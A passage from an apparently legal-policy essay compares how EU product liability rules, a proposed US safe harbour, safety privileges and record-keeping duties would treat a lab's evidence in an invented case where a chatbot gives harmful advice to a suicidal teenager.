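A lab can't defend itself under the directive by showing that it never tested for the self-harm failure. Article 11 excuses a manufacturer only if the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. Most European countries also don't award punitive damages, so a record showing executives knew of the flaw usually adds little to what the company pays. In the invented example about whether a test is worth its cost, removing the doubled damages would turn testing from a $1.5 million loss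 into a $1.5 million gain.

All 27 member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), of the law firm Reed Smith, surveyed their progress in September and found many behind schedule.

| Stage in September 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
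| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since passed its law, which takes effect on 9 December, as Nicolas reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Other countries may have followed during the autumn. A directive normally can't be enforced against a private company until national law implements it, so a family in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old rules until then. Ireland's delay matters more than most because OpenAI, Google and Meta have their European headquarters there.

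The national laws also differ. Lanphear and colleagues note that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which could make the presumption for complicated products easier to trigger. Finland will keep its rule that a manufacturer is liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered.

No judgment under the new directive can exist yet, but two earlier rulings by the EU's highest court give some idea of how its presumptions might work. In 2015 the court held that a pacemaker could count as defective because its product group had an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. In 2017 it let national courts infer a vaccine's defect from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus, according to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*. The pacemaker ruling is more promising for claims about chatbots,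 because a lab's test results could show that a whole version of a model failed too often.

Companies fear that they will have to pay for harm their products didn't cause. The European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the Article 10 presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. The fear has some basis, because rebutting a presumption about a model with billions of weights may be as hard for the company as proving the point would have been for the family. But the company has the model, the logs and the engineers, so it is better placed to try.

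The directive doesn't cover ordinary negligence claims. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have added disclosure duties for some of these claims, but later withdrew it. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

### Trading disclosure for limited liability

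A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if the company meets certain conditions. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which would shield AI developers from some civil claims if they published a model card and the model's specification, documented known failures, and kept the documents up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness or fraud.

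The bill covers only AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve clients, on the theory that the professional can read the documentation and judge when to trust the product, so it wouldn't apply to a teenager talking to ChatGPT. The bill doesn't appear to have left committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. No federal safe harbour of this kind appears to have become law by early December 2026. A bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 would instead create a federal product liability claim against AI developers.

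The closest working example is the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. People who believe a covered vaccine injured them must first apply to a fund, which is financed by a tax on each dose and has paid out more than $5 billion without requiring proof of fault. In return, the Act protects manufacturers from many lawsuits. It also protects manufacturers that complied with federal rules from punitive damages, unless they committed fraud or intentionally withheld safety information from the regulator. But the Act also required manufacturers to report certain side effects, so its history can't show that limited liability made them more open.

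Injured people could lose a lot in a trade like this. The vaccine fund at least compensates them for giving up claims. The RISE Act includes no fund, so a client harmed by a protected product could learn how it failed and still recover nothing from its developer. The client could still sue the professional, but a consumer using a chatbot alone has no one else to sue. Companies might also earn the protection with vague documents. Congress could reduce that risk by withdrawing the protection from a developer that knew of a failure and left it out.

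Federal legislation could also weaken the duties that states have imposed. Axios reported that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to override state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but Congress could override one, and Senate Bill 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. If a federal safe harbour replaced the state laws, it would have to require at least as much disclosure to leave plaintiffs no worse off.

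### One failed test under each approach

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. In March 2027 a lab's red team finds that a new chatbot gives harmful advice in 8% of long test conversations with a suicidal user. Engineers reduce this to 3%, and the lab releases the chatbot in June. In October a teenager dies after a similar conversation with it. In November the lab retrains the model, and the failure rate drops to 0.2%.

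Under current American law, the parents could demand the March log, the later test that found 3%, and the launch memo. Rule 407 would not exclude any of them, because all three predate the death. The parents could also obtain the records of the November fix and, where *Ault* applies, use them to prove a defect. A lab that expected this would have a reason to describe the first fix as "improved" and leave out the 3%, or to have its lawyers direct the second test.

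A privilege modelled on the Patient Safety Act would remove that reason. The engineers could write that the chatbot still failed in 3% of conversations and send the analysis to an outside safety organisation. The parents would have the chats and could ask for supervised queries to the June version. Their expert might measure a similar failure rate, which would support a claim of defective design. But the parents would struggle to prove that anyone at the lab knew about the failures, so punitive damages would be much harder to win. The lab would also have less reason to finish the repair, because a jury might never learn that the lab had left it unfinished.

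The California and New York record duties would change very little, since the failure isn't a "catastrophic risk" under those laws. If lawmakers extended the duties to self-harm, the lab would have to publish a summary with both figures and keep the transcripts. The parents could read the summary before they sued and then ask for the rest. Engineers would record whatever the law listed, though they might become more cautious about optional tests.

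If the family lived in Germany, the chats would probably make their claim plausible enough for a court to order disclosure. The March log would help prove the defect and would defeat any argument that nobody could have discovered the problem. A lab with no test records would have little evidence to rebut a presumption, so labs would have good reason to test thoroughly and keep the results.

One weakness of the directive is that the lab might prefer to withhold the log, accept the presumption of a defect, and fight only about whether the chatbot caused the death. Withholding the log would also keep it from American plaintiffs, who could use it to seek punitive damages. The test proposed by Cen and colleagues would allow a similar choice. If the lab was based in California, the German parents could also ask an American court for the log. A federal statute, section 1782 of Title 28, lets a court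 order evidence from a company in its district for use in a foreign lawsuit, though the judge can refuse.

The RISE Act would not protect the lab, because the teenager used the chatbot as a consumer. Under a broader safe harbour, the lab would publish the 8% and 3% figures before release to earn its protection, so the parents would have the most important facts without discovery. They could still win compensation if the safe harbour shielded the lab only from punitive damages, but full immunity would bar their claim despite the evidence.

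| Approach | What the parents would obtain | What the lab would have reason to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Current American law | The log, both results and the launch memo, unless privileged | Enough to fix the model, in careful language |
| Safety privilege | The chats and supervised queries, but probably not the analysis | A frank account, including the remaining 3% |
| Record duty extended to self-harm | A published summary, then the transcripts in discovery | Whatever the law lists, perhaps little more |
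| EU product liability directive | The log, or a presumption that the chatbot was defective | Thorough tests that could rebut a presumption |
| Broad safe harbour | The published results, with limited or no damages | Every known failure, if leaving one out ends the protection |

Lawmakers could combine the more useful parts by requiring labs to record and keep self-harm tests, letting courts presume a defect when a lab withholds them, and barring punitive damages for a failure that the lab disclosed before release and was working to fix. The parents would then get the log and full compensation, and the lab would no longer face punitive damages for having found the problem. The rule would need a firm repair requirement. Otherwise, a lab could publish the 3% figure, leave the chatbot unchanged, and treat the warning as permission to keep selling it.
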